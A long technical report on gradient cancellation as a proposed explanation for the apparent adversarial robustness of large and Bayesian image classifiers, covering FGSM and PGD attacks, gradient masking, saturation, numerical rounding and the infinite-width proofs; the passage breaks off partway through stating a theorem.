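# Gradient cancellation and the apparent robustness of large neural networks to adversarial attacks

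## Adversarial attacks, input gradients and network size

Gradient cancellation is a proposed explanation of why very large neural networks often seem to resist adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer. The usual attacks follow a gradient, which gives the direction in which the network's error grows fastest. If a prediction averages over many networks whose gradients point in opposing directions, the gradients can nearly cancel out, leaving the attacker with no useful direction to follow. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real networks and whether it makes them any safer.

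Most of the research uses image classifiers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels enters the network as 784 numbers. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in successive layers, using many adjustable numbers called weights, and outputs a probability for each class. A loss function compares these probabilities with the correct label, and the loss falls as the probability of the correct class rises. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of pictures. An attacker then alters a picture to raise the loss, without changing the weights.

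Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as a maximisation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the change that the attacker makes. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. An adversarial example is any input $x+\delta$ within the budget that the network misclassifies, whether or not it has the highest loss. Attackers maximise the loss because it is a smooth stand-in for misclassification.

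An attack's budget, $\epsilon$, limits the size of the change to an image, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, though all of them may change at once. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the limit applies to the straight-line length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, sets the $\ell_\infty$ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. That is eight of the 255 brightness steps between black and full intensity, small enough that the true label should stay the same. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that real attackers are not bound by such limits, but defends their use because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more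 realistic conditions too.

### One step and many steps

The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, gives for each input number the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

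Every input number goes up by $\epsilon$ if that raises the loss and down by $\epsilon$ if that does.

Suppose a classifier with two inputs and two classes, A and B, computes the score $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.7$, gives class A the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and predicts A whenever the score is positive. For the input $(0.5, 0.5)$, whose correct class is A, the score is 0.2, the probability of A is 0.55, and the loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) is 0.60. The input gradient is $(-0.90, 1.35)$, so the loss grows when the first number falls and the second rises. FGSM with a budget of 0.2 therefore moves the input to $(0.3, 0.7)$. The score drops to −0.8 and the probability of A to 0.31, so the classifier predicts B.

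The score fell by 1.0, which is the budget times the summed sizes of the two weights, $0.2 \times (2+3)$. Images are easy to attack because this sum includes a weight for every pixel. With 784 pixels and weights of average size 1, a budget of only 0.01 would shift the score by 7.84. FGSM is exact for a linear classifier like this one, so no other change within the $\ell_\infty$ budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and at a budget of 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

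Random noise of the same size is a far weaker attack, because its positive and negative contributions to the weighted sum mostly cancel. Finding failures by random testing is also slow. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Attackers use gradients to avoid this search.

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

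$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest point inside it. With steps of 0.05, the input above moves through $(0.45, 0.55)$, $(0.40, 0.60)$ and $(0.35, 0.65)$ to $(0.30, 0.70)$. A fifth step would reach $(0.25, 0.75)$, and the projection would return it to $(0.30, 0.70)$. FGSM reached the same point in one step. The slope of a linear score never changes, so the extra steps don't improve the attack.

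Neural networks are not linear, and a little curvature can make FGSM fail where PGD succeeds. Suppose we add the term $6.25(x_1 - x_2)^2$ to the score. At $(0.5, 0.5)$ the term and its slope are both zero, so the score, the gradient and the FGSM step don't change. But at $(0.3, 0.7)$, where FGSM lands, the term is 1.0. This brings the score back to 0.2, so the classifier still outputs A and the attack fails. PGD reaches a score of 0.0125 after its first step and −0.05 after its second, at $(0.40, 0.60)$, where the classifier outputs B. This adversarial example is within the budget, but FGSM's single large step went past it.

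*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as a method built for speed, and Carlini and colleagues advise against using it as the only test of robustness. PGD is better suited to that role. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. This conjecture assumes that the attacker has usable gradients.

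### What a failed attack shows

Robust accuracy is the usual measure of a defender's success. Croce and colleagues define its ideal form as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute this for a network of realistic size, and the problem is NP-hard (intractable in the worst case) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack.

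Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and PGD finds adversarial examples for 300 of those. The reported robust accuracy is 65%. Anyone can verify the 300 failures by running the network on the adversarial examples, but a better attack might also succeed on some or all of the other 650 images. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) notes that when an attack fails, either the classifier is robust on that image or the attack was too weak to find an adversarial example that exists. Certification methods give lower bounds by proving that no adversarial example exists within some distance of an image, but these bounds are often far too pessimistic.

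The gap between reported and true robust accuracy has been large in practice. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-attacked more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers for nearly all of them, by more than 10% for 13 models. They attribute the overestimates to PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss function. Zimmermann and colleagues planted adversarial examples in modified versions of 13 published defences, and 11 of the original evaluations failed to find them. Another cause, and the one most relevant here, is gradient masking, in which a model has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them.

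Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks. Black-box attackers lack this access. Some send inputs to the model and observe its outputs, while others build adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the target. In principle, the white-box attacker is stronger because they can also use black-box methods. But a white-box attack that relies only on the gradient loses this advantage when the gradient is uninformative.

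### Width and over-parameterisation

A layer's width is its number of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. Widening a network means adding neurons to its existing layers. In a network with one hidden layer that sorts 784-pixel images into ten classes, each hidden neuron has 784 incoming and ten outgoing weights, so ten hidden neurons give 7,940 weights and a thousand give 794,000.

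Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, call a network over-parameterised when its capacity exceeds what it needs to fit the training data perfectly. The threshold depends on the data as well as the network, so a width that is more than enough for a thousand images may be too small for a million. In practice, the error on ordinary test images often keeps falling as over-parameterised networks grow, although older statistical theory predicts that such networks will memorise their training data and do badly on new inputs.

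An over-parameterised network can fit the same training images with many different settings of its weights. This matters for adversarial robustness because settings that give the same predictions on the training images may give different ones on nearby inputs, which is where an attacker searches. Ordinary training picks one setting, while a Bayesian neural network keeps many.

### Bayesian neural networks

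A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights in place of a single value for each. The user starts from a prior, $p(w)$, which states how plausible each setting of the weights $w$ is before any data arrive; a bell curve centred on zero for every weight is the common choice. The likelihood, $p(D|w)$, measures how well a setting fits the training data $D$. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior:

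$$p(w|D) \propto p(D|w)\,p(w)$$

Settings that fit the data well and were plausible to begin with get a high posterior probability. To classify an input, one draws $n$ settings from the posterior, runs the input through each of the resulting networks, and averages:

$$f(x|D) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x, w_i)$$

If three sampled networks give the class "7" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the Bayesian network averages these and gives it 0.7. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, describe ordinary training as the case where the posterior is concentrated at its single highest point, so there is only one network and nothing to average.

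The posterior is hard to compute because the formula above leaves out a scaling constant, and finding that constant requires summing over every possible setting of perhaps a million weights. Researchers therefore approximate the posterior by sampling or optimisation.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples of a network's weights from their posterior distribution. It treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a landscape where more probable settings are lower. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while, and then accepts or rejects the place where it ends up. Repeating this produces a chain of settings that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, though this is guaranteed only in the limit of an infinitely long chain. HMC uses gradients with respect to the weights, which are unrelated to the attacker's input gradient. The method takes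 a great deal of computation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) calls the full-data version of HMC the most precise tool available for studying these posteriors, and reports spreading the sampling over hundreds of TPUs, Google's specialised chips. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, put HMC's practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights, although Carbone and colleagues had used it on a network of about 1.8 million.

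Variational inference (VI) approximates the posterior by optimisation. The user picks a simple family of distributions, such as an independent bell curve for each weight, and VI adjusts the centres and spreads to bring the result as close as possible to the posterior. This takes much less computation than HMC and works on large networks, but VI cannot match the true posterior exactly if it lies outside the chosen family. The approximation also tends to be too narrow. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* that when a posterior has too little spread, the sampled networks are nearly alike and their average behaves much like one ordinary network. Any protection that depends on differences among the sampled networks should therefore be weaker under VI than under HMC.

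### Size and apparent robustness

Larger networks often score better under gradient-based attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that capacity is important for withstanding PGD. Ali Borji's replication study, *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (2022), and Gupta and colleagues reached similar conclusions, though other work suggests the opposite. Gradient cancellation is one possible explanation. Carbone and colleagues proposed it for Bayesian networks, and Bortolussi and colleagues later suggested, tentatively, that wide networks with ordinary training may share part of the benefit. Critics reply that a good score can be an artefact of the attack, and Feng and colleagues attribute the reported robustness of Bayesian networks to errors in how the attacks were run. It is therefore unclear whether extra width removes adversarial examples near an input or only the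 gradient that leads to them.

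## What gradient cancellation is and what it is not

Gradient cancellation occurs when large input gradients point in opposing directions, so that their average is close to zero. If three networks have gradients of 2, −3 and 1 for some pixel, the average is zero because they cancel. If all three gradients are zero, the average is also zero, but nothing has cancelled. An attacker who computes only the average can't distinguish the two cases.

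One way to measure cancellation is to divide the length of the average gradient by the average length of the individual gradients. The ratio is 1 when all the gradients are identical and 0 when they cancel completely. Even at a ratio of 0, each network may be easy to attack on its own. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that, in the infinitely wide Bayesian networks their proof covers, the mean of the gradients vanishes but their variance generally does not.

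### How fast an average shrinks

Suppose that $n$ networks have independent gradients. For a given pixel, each gradient is as likely to be positive as negative, and its typical size (its standard deviation) is $s$. The variance of the average is then $s^2/n$, so its typical size is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Entries of size 1 fall to about 0.1 when $n$ is 100 and to about 0.01 when $n$ is 10,000. Each tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many networks.

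Networks trained on the same data are unlikely to have independent gradients, though. If each pair of gradients has a correlation of $\rho$, the typical size of the average is

$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With $s = 1$ and a correlation of only 0.04, the average is 0.22 for 100 networks, and it never falls below 0.2 however many networks are added.

Some evidence suggests that the gradients of real networks share a direction. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) drew 15 networks from an approximate posterior for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They built adversarial examples in 50 small steps, following the gradient of a different sampled network at each step, and tested them on a separately trained network of the same design. About 94% of the attacks succeeded, against 65% when all the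 steps used one ordinary network. If the sampled gradients had largely cancelled, the steps would have undone one another. The result doesn't contradict a proof about infinite width, because these networks were of ordinary width and their posterior was approximate, but it is evidence against assuming that gradients are independent in practice.

### Why signs can survive

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of 0.001 moves a pixel as far as an entry of 1. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their result, since FGSM could still work on a near-zero averaged gradient if its signs remained meaningful.

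A sign is meaningful when it reflects a tendency the networks share. Suppose each network's gradient for a pixel is 0.02 plus independent noise of size 1. Averaging 100 networks leaves noise of about 0.1, five times the shared part, and the average has the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 10,000 networks leaves noise of 0.01, and the sign is right 98% of the time. Averaging more networks therefore makes the entries smaller but gives the attacker a better direction.

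An attack can fail even if it perturbs the input in the right direction. When the perturbation is small, an FGSM step raises the loss about a hundred times less if the deployed model's true gradient is a hundred times smaller. A consistent sign therefore helps most when the attacker's computed gradient is much smaller than the model's real sensitivity to its input.

### Two gradients for one averaged prediction

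An attacker can compute two different gradients for a model that averages the predictions of several networks. The average of the loss gradients comes from computing each network's loss gradient separately and then averaging:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_i(x), y)$$

The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss comes from averaging the predictions first:

$$\nabla_x L\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x),\, y\right)$$

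The user of the model receives the averaged prediction, so the second formula describes the deployed function.

If the attacker's objective is a linear function of the outputs, the order of averaging and taking the gradient makes no difference, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, rely on this when they attack classifiers that transform their input at random, since the gradient of the expected output equals the expected gradient of the output. The proof for infinitely wide Bayesian networks also concerns the gradients of outputs. The order does matter for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, because it is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, and the logarithm is not linear.

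Two networks with a single input $x$ illustrate the difference. Each network computes a score, called a logit $z$, and converts it into the probability of the correct class with the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $x = 0$, this probability is 0.9 for network 1 and 0.5 for network 2. Network 1's logit falls by 5 for each unit increase in $x$, and network 2's rises by 1.

The loss gradient of one network is $-(1-p)$ times the slope of its logit. This is $-0.1 \times -5 = 0.5$ for network 1 and $-0.5 \times 1 = -0.5$ for network 2. Both gradients are sizeable, but their average is exactly zero. The averaged probability, however, is 0.7, and its slope is the average of each network's $p(1-p)$ times its logit slope, or $(-0.45 + 0.25)/2 = -0.10$. The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss is therefore $-(-0.10)/0.7 \approx 0.14$, so an attacker who uses it would increase $x$.

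| $x$ | Network 1 | Network 2 | Averaged probability | Average of the loss gradients | Gradient of the averaged prediction's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.999 | 0.27 | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| −0.1 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.71 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 2.22 | 0.09 |

With a budget of 1, FGSM moves the input to $x = 1$ if it uses the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. The averaged probability there is 0.39, so the model misclassifies the input. If FGSM uses the average of the loss gradients instead, it doesn't move the input, so an evaluator would record the model as robust.

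PGD often begins from a random point within the budget, but this is not a complete remedy. From $x = -0.1$, the average of the loss gradients is negative and leads the attacker to $x = -1$, where the model is still right. The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss is positive at the same point and leads to the adversarial example. (From $x = -0.5$, both would lead the wrong way.)

The two gradients differ only in how they weight the networks. If $p_i$ is the probability that network $i$ gives the correct class, and $L_i$ is its loss, then the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss is

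$$\frac{\sum_i p_i \nabla_x L_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

In the example, network 1 has a weight of 0.64 and network 2 a weight of 0.36, while the plain average gives each 0.5. When every network gives the correct class almost the same probability, the weights are almost equal and the two gradients are nearly the same. This is the case at the start of an attack if all the networks fit the image very well. As the input moves away from the original image, the networks' probabilities can diverge, and so can the two gradients.

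For convex losses such as cross-entropy, Feng and colleagues call the average of the loss gradients the weaker attack. With such a loss, the average of the networks' losses is never lower than the loss of their averaged prediction. The attacker can therefore raise the average loss by making one network very wrong while barely worsening the averaged prediction. In the example, the average loss rises from 0.40 to 0.66 between $x = 0$ and $x = -1$, almost entirely because of network 2, but the model still gives the right answer.

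Researchers used the averaged loss gradient before the argument about Bayesian networks began. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses it to attack ensembles of classifiers. *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) treats the mean of the members' gradients as the ensemble's gradient, and trains the members so that their gradients differ as much as possible. This training reduces the averaged gradient by design, so a small averaged gradient is poor evidence that the defence works.

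Bortolussi and colleagues define the attacker's goal as raising the average loss, and the average of the loss gradients is the correct gradient for that goal. But their model predicts by averaging outputs, and they count an input as an adversarial example only if that prediction changes.

### Flat functions

A tiny gradient may mean that the model's output hardly changes near the input. If a smooth function has a gradient of zero at every point within the budget, it is constant there and no adversarial example exists. More generally, under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, a smooth score can change by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest value, within the budget, of the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries. Proving that this bound is smaller than the model's margin would prove robustness.

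A zero gradient only at the starting image proves much less, even when it is the true gradient of the deployed function. If we change the slope of network 2's logit from 1 to 1.8, the two contributions to the slope of the averaged probability become −0.45 and 0.45, so the averaged prediction has a gradient of exactly zero at $x = 0$. At $x = 1$, network 1 gives the correct class a probability of 0.06 and network 2 gives it 0.86. Their average is 0.46, so the model is wrong. The cancellation is real, but it holds at one point and the adversarial example lies a short distance away. For cancellation to make a model robust, it must hold across the whole neighbourhood that the attacker may search.

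### Saturation

A single network can also have a tiny loss gradient because it is very confident. With two classes, the gradient is $-(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit. The factor $1-p$ is 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ and a millionth at $p = 0.999999$, but the logit may still be very sensitive to the input. With more classes, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. When one probability is close to 1, the softmax is saturated, meaning that small changes in the logits barely affect its output.

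In the two-class case, saturation multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same small number, so the direction stays correct. Cancellation subtracts gradients from one another, and the direction of the remainder may be little more than noise. An attacker can therefore undo saturation by shrinking the logits or attacking them directly, but neither step produces a shared direction if the networks don't have one.

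The two effects can also occur together. In the two-network example, network 1's logit is five times as steep as network 2's, but its higher confidence scales its gradient down by an extra factor of five, so the loss gradients cancel exactly. The average slope of the logits is −2, which points towards the adversarial example.

*Strength in Numbers* (2018), which studies ensembles trained on adversarial examples, accounts for this risk. Each ensemble member applies a softmax before the model averages the probabilities, so saturation inside the members could mask the gradient. The study therefore removes the softmax, attacks the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, and doubles the number of PGD steps until accuracy stops falling.

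An early case of saturation as an apparent defence appears in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017), which examined a proposal to train networks so that their neurons saturate. Brendel and Bethge trained a small network of sigmoid neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, with a penalty that pushed the outputs towards 0 or 1. Without the penalty, FGSM cut accuracy to 2.5%. With it, the network scored 97.2% on clean images and 96.6% under FGSM.

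The saturated network was no more robust than the ordinary one. More than 98% of its gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in the ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged. Brendel and Bethge then made the sigmoids less steep, which hardly altered their outputs but gave a stable gradient. When they used that gradient to attack the original network, its accuracy fell to 1.7%.

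The unmodified FGSM still succeeded on 62% of the few images whose gradients had at least one non-zero entry, although Brendel and Bethge suspected that these tiny remaining values were partly rounding errors. They had no access to the original proposal's code, so they could not confirm that its networks failed for the same reason.

### Rounding to zero

Computers usually store a network's numbers in 32 bits, and sufficiently small numbers become zero. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) traced this effect in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, which studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. For one image, the network's two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The exact probability of the second class is about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, but the smallest 32-bit number with full precision is about $10^{-38}$, and the computer rounded the two probabilities to 1 and 0. The gradient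 of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the correct label, which was also 1 and 0, so the gradient was exactly zero. It was therefore zero in every earlier layer too. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 kept a gradient because its second probability was about $10^{-16}$.

These classifiers had no defence. In a 20-layer network trained on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, all 1,000 images the team tested had a zero gradient at the first step of PGD. Gubri and colleagues had reported something very close five years earlier, although Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe this in undefended models. In the ordinary networks that Gubri and colleagues studied for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, about 78% to 92% of gradients were shorter than $10^{-8}$.

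An attack with cross-entropy left the ballot network's accuracy at 100% for every budget, including 255/255. At that budget the attacker can replace the image with any other, so the result shows that the attack failed. When Mahmood and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss with the difference between the logits, accuracy at the full budget fell to zero.

However, the same network still classified every image correctly under the repaired attack at a budget of 8/255. A second network of the same design, trained on a harder set that included ambiguous marks, appeared to have 30.4% robust accuracy at that budget under cross-entropy but had 0% under the repaired attack. Rounding affected both networks, but only the second was fragile at that budget, so a vanished gradient doesn't show whether a network is robust.

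Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, developed a general correction. At every step of the attack, they divide the logits by the current gap between the two largest and multiply by a factor chosen to limit rounding errors. For the ballot image above, a factor of 1 shrinks the gap from 97.8 to 1. The multiplier on the gradient rises from about $10^{-43}$ to about 0.003, which a computer can represent easily.

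Yu and colleagues attacked 15 defended CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. One model's robust accuracy was 79.12% with ordinary cross-entropy but 40.12% with the corrected version. An older loss that uses the logits without exponentials gave 40.07%, which suggests that the exponentials caused the problem. For the other 14 models, the correction lowered measured accuracy by between 0.6 and 3.2 percentage points. Rounding is therefore usually a small source of error in tests of defended models, but if evaluators don't check for it, it can occasionally account for about half the reported score.

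### Shattered and random gradients

By 2018, so many defences had failed through faulty gradients that researchers began to classify the causes. Athalye and colleagues used the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They described three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step without a usable derivative, or because of numerical instability.
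- Stochastic gradients vary from one calculation to the next because the defence uses randomness when it makes a prediction.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, as when a defence repeatedly processes the input before classifying it.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, and found that seven relied on such gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Without additional adversarial training, six of the defences had an accuracy of 9% or less under these attacks, and the seventh had 55%.

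A staircase function is a clear example of a shattered gradient. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) considers a classifier that first rounds each input number up to a multiple of 1/255. The rounding barely affects the predictions, but it turns the function into tiny flat steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER, a robustness score based on gradients at randomly sampled points, would rate this classifier as extremely robust.

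Suppose the linear classifier from the previous section rounds its inputs in this way. FGSM now finds no gradient at $(0.5, 0.5)$, but $(0.3, 0.7)$ is still an adversarial example. The attack of Athalye and colleagues applies the rounding when it computes the output but ignores it when it computes the gradient. This recovers the original direction and finds the adversarial example. Averaging plays no part in FGSM's failure or the second attack's success, because no opposing gradients are involved.

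Averaging helps the attacker when gradients are stochastic. If a defence resizes each image at random, the gradient from one draw may be misleading, but the average over many draws approaches the gradient of the expected output. Averaging cancels the random parts of the gradients and leaves the part they share. Gradient cancellation, as this report uses the term, requires that shared part to be close to zero as well.

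None of the three categories describes that situation exactly. Goodfellow defines gradient masking more broadly, as any defence that works by making gradients too small, too noisy or too misleading to be useful. Cancellation counts as masking under this definition if adversarial examples remain within the perturbation budget. If none remain, the small gradient correctly indicates that the model is robust.

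### The deployed function or the attacker's estimate

Gubri and colleagues checked directly whether small averaged gradients came from cancellation. They computed gradients for 10,000 MNIST test images in 15 sampled networks and counted a gradient as vanished if its length was below $10^{-8}$. In a small network with an HMC posterior, 85.61% of the individual gradients had already vanished before averaging, so cancellation can't explain those. After averaging, the figure was 85.62%.

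The VI results were less clear. In the same small network, 60.61% of the gradients had vanished before averaging and 82.00% afterwards, so averaging coincided with further losses. But averaging 15 independent gradients shrinks them only about fourfold, which would rarely take a gradient of ordinary size below $10^{-8}$. The threshold also misses moderate cancellation, so a gradient that averaging reduces from 1 to 0.25 counts as unchanged. The measurement shows that most of the vanished gradients in these networks had a cause other than cancellation, but it does not rule out cancellation in the rest.

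A claim that cancellation protects a model therefore holds only if the cancellation belongs to the deployed function, not just to the attacker's estimate of its gradient. An evaluator can check this by computing the gradient of the prediction the user receives, with enough numerical precision to avoid false zeros. If that gradient is large while the average of the loss gradients is small, the cancellation is only in the estimate. If both are small and the individual gradients are large, the cancellation belongs to the deployed function at that input, and the evaluator must still search the rest of the perturbation budget.

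The answer also depends on whether the model reuses the same sampled networks for every prediction. If it always averages the same 50, the gradient left after averaging is the true gradient of the deployed function, and a white-box attacker can follow it. If it draws 50 new networks each time, part of the gradient the attacker computes is specific to the attacker's draw and will be different when the model classifies the altered image. A single network with fixed weights has only one prediction and one loss gradient for each image, so this mismatch can't arise. Any cancellation would have to occur among the contributions of its neurons.

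## The proof that gradients cancel in infinitely wide Bayesian networks

The same six researchers argue for gradient cancellation in Bayesian networks in two papers, Carbone et al. (2020) and Bortolussi et al. (2022). They start with networks that fit real data perfectly, which can be steep only in directions in which real data never vary. For each of these networks, another fits the data equally well and slopes the opposite way in those directions. If the posterior gives both the same weight, their gradients average to zero. The cancellation would then be a property of the deployed function, at least for a model that averages over the whole posterior.

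### Gradients that point away from the data

The corner pixels are black in every MNIST image, so real inputs fill only part of the 784-dimensional input space. Researchers often assume that these inputs lie on a lower-dimensional set called the data manifold. Slightly thickening a pen stroke moves an image along the manifold, while an attacker who brightens a corner moves it off the manifold at a right angle. The orthogonal gradient is the component of the input gradient at a right angle to the manifold.

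Carbone and colleagues assume unlimited training data and a network wide enough that, by earlier convergence results, gradient descent reaches zero loss everywhere on the data manifold. Because the loss is zero all along the manifold, its gradient with respect to the input has no component along the manifold. If the manifold filled a ball around some image, the gradient would be zero throughout the ball, and every gradient-based attack confined to it would fail. So if a perfectly trained network is vulnerable at some image, the data manifold around that image must have lower dimension than the input space. Carbone and colleagues note that the converse is false, because the network can still be safe at many points when the manifold is low-dimensional.

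Both papers hold that such a network generally keeps a non-zero orthogonal loss gradient, but this can't be exactly right for the usual losses. The loss gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by the gradient of the output. With squared error, that slope is twice the error, so it is zero wherever the loss is zero. With cross-entropy, saturation shrinks the slope towards zero. Each network's loss gradient therefore vanishes at zero loss without any averaging. The output can still be steep enough to produce an adversarial example a short distance away. The argument is stronger as a claim about output gradients, and the later proof takes that form.

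There is evidence that training leaves steep outputs in these directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that two-layer ReLU networks trained on data from a flat, lower-dimensional set can have a large gradient at right angles to it, and that this gradient grows as the dimension of the data falls. (A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise.) According to the paper, a large gradient at one point guarantees an adversarial example only if the network is also smooth enough for the slope to persist.

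### An opposite for every network

Suppose the inputs have two numbers and all the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$. Two functions that fit perfectly are

$$f_+(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 3(x_1 - x_2), \qquad f_-(x) = x_1 + x_2 - 3(x_1 - x_2).$$

At $(1, 1)$ both give 2. At $(1.1, 0.9)$, just off the line, the first gives 2.6 and the second 1.4. Their slopes across the line are equal and opposite, and the average of their outputs is 2 at both points.

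Carbone and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained network always has such a counterpart. They add a small correction to the network's function around the attacked image. The correction is zero on the data manifold, so the fit does not change, but its slope at that image reverses the orthogonal gradient. A sufficiently wide network can represent the corrected function. The counterpart depends on the image, so one that reverses the gradient at one digit may not do so at another.

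Bortolussi and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more general argument. They use a result from geometry to extend a smooth function on a manifold to the surrounding space, with any choice of slopes orthogonal to the manifold. They then apply a theorem that wide networks can approximate both the values and the slopes of a smooth function. A network can therefore fit all real data and still have an orthogonal gradient of any size.

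### Equal likelihood is not equal weight

Carbone and colleagues finish their 2020 argument by comparing the posterior probabilities of networks that agree on the data manifold. These networks have the same likelihood, so they also have the same posterior probability if the prior is uninformative, meaning that it favours no setting of the weights over another. They accept either a uniform prior or a wide bell curve as uninformative. They conclude that opposite gradients cancel, and present this as a theorem.

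However, the average gradient may not be zero even if every network has a counterpart with the opposite gradient. Suppose the posterior contains three equally probable networks whose orthogonal gradients are 2, 2 and −2. Each has an opposite in the set, but the average is 0.67. In a continuous space of weights, the average can also differ from zero if the weights that produce positive gradients occupy a larger region than those that produce negative ones. A bell-curve prior can also prevent cancellation, because the opposite network may need larger weights, which have a lower prior probability.

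Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They state that the result holds for an average over a distribution only if the weights producing a given gradient have the same total probability as those producing its opposite. They also describe the 2020 result as a conjecture, which they set out to prove by a different method in the new paper.

### The proof through Gaussian processes

The new proof replaces the posterior over weights with a distribution over functions. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. Its kernel, $K(x, x')$, gives the covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$. The larger this covariance is, the more an observation at one input affects the prediction at the other.

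Wide Bayesian networks approach Gaussian processes because their output is a sum of contributions from many neurons with random weights, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. The prior on each weight must narrow as the layer widens, or the sum would grow without limit. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) establishes the convergence under the prior for networks with several hidden layers. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020), by Hron, Bahri and colleagues, extends it to the posterior.

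The theorem of Bortolussi and colleagues concerns a Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero, trained by regression on $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ whose targets may contain normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. It has two conditions:

- The data manifold is a linear subspace, which means a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set that passes through the origin.
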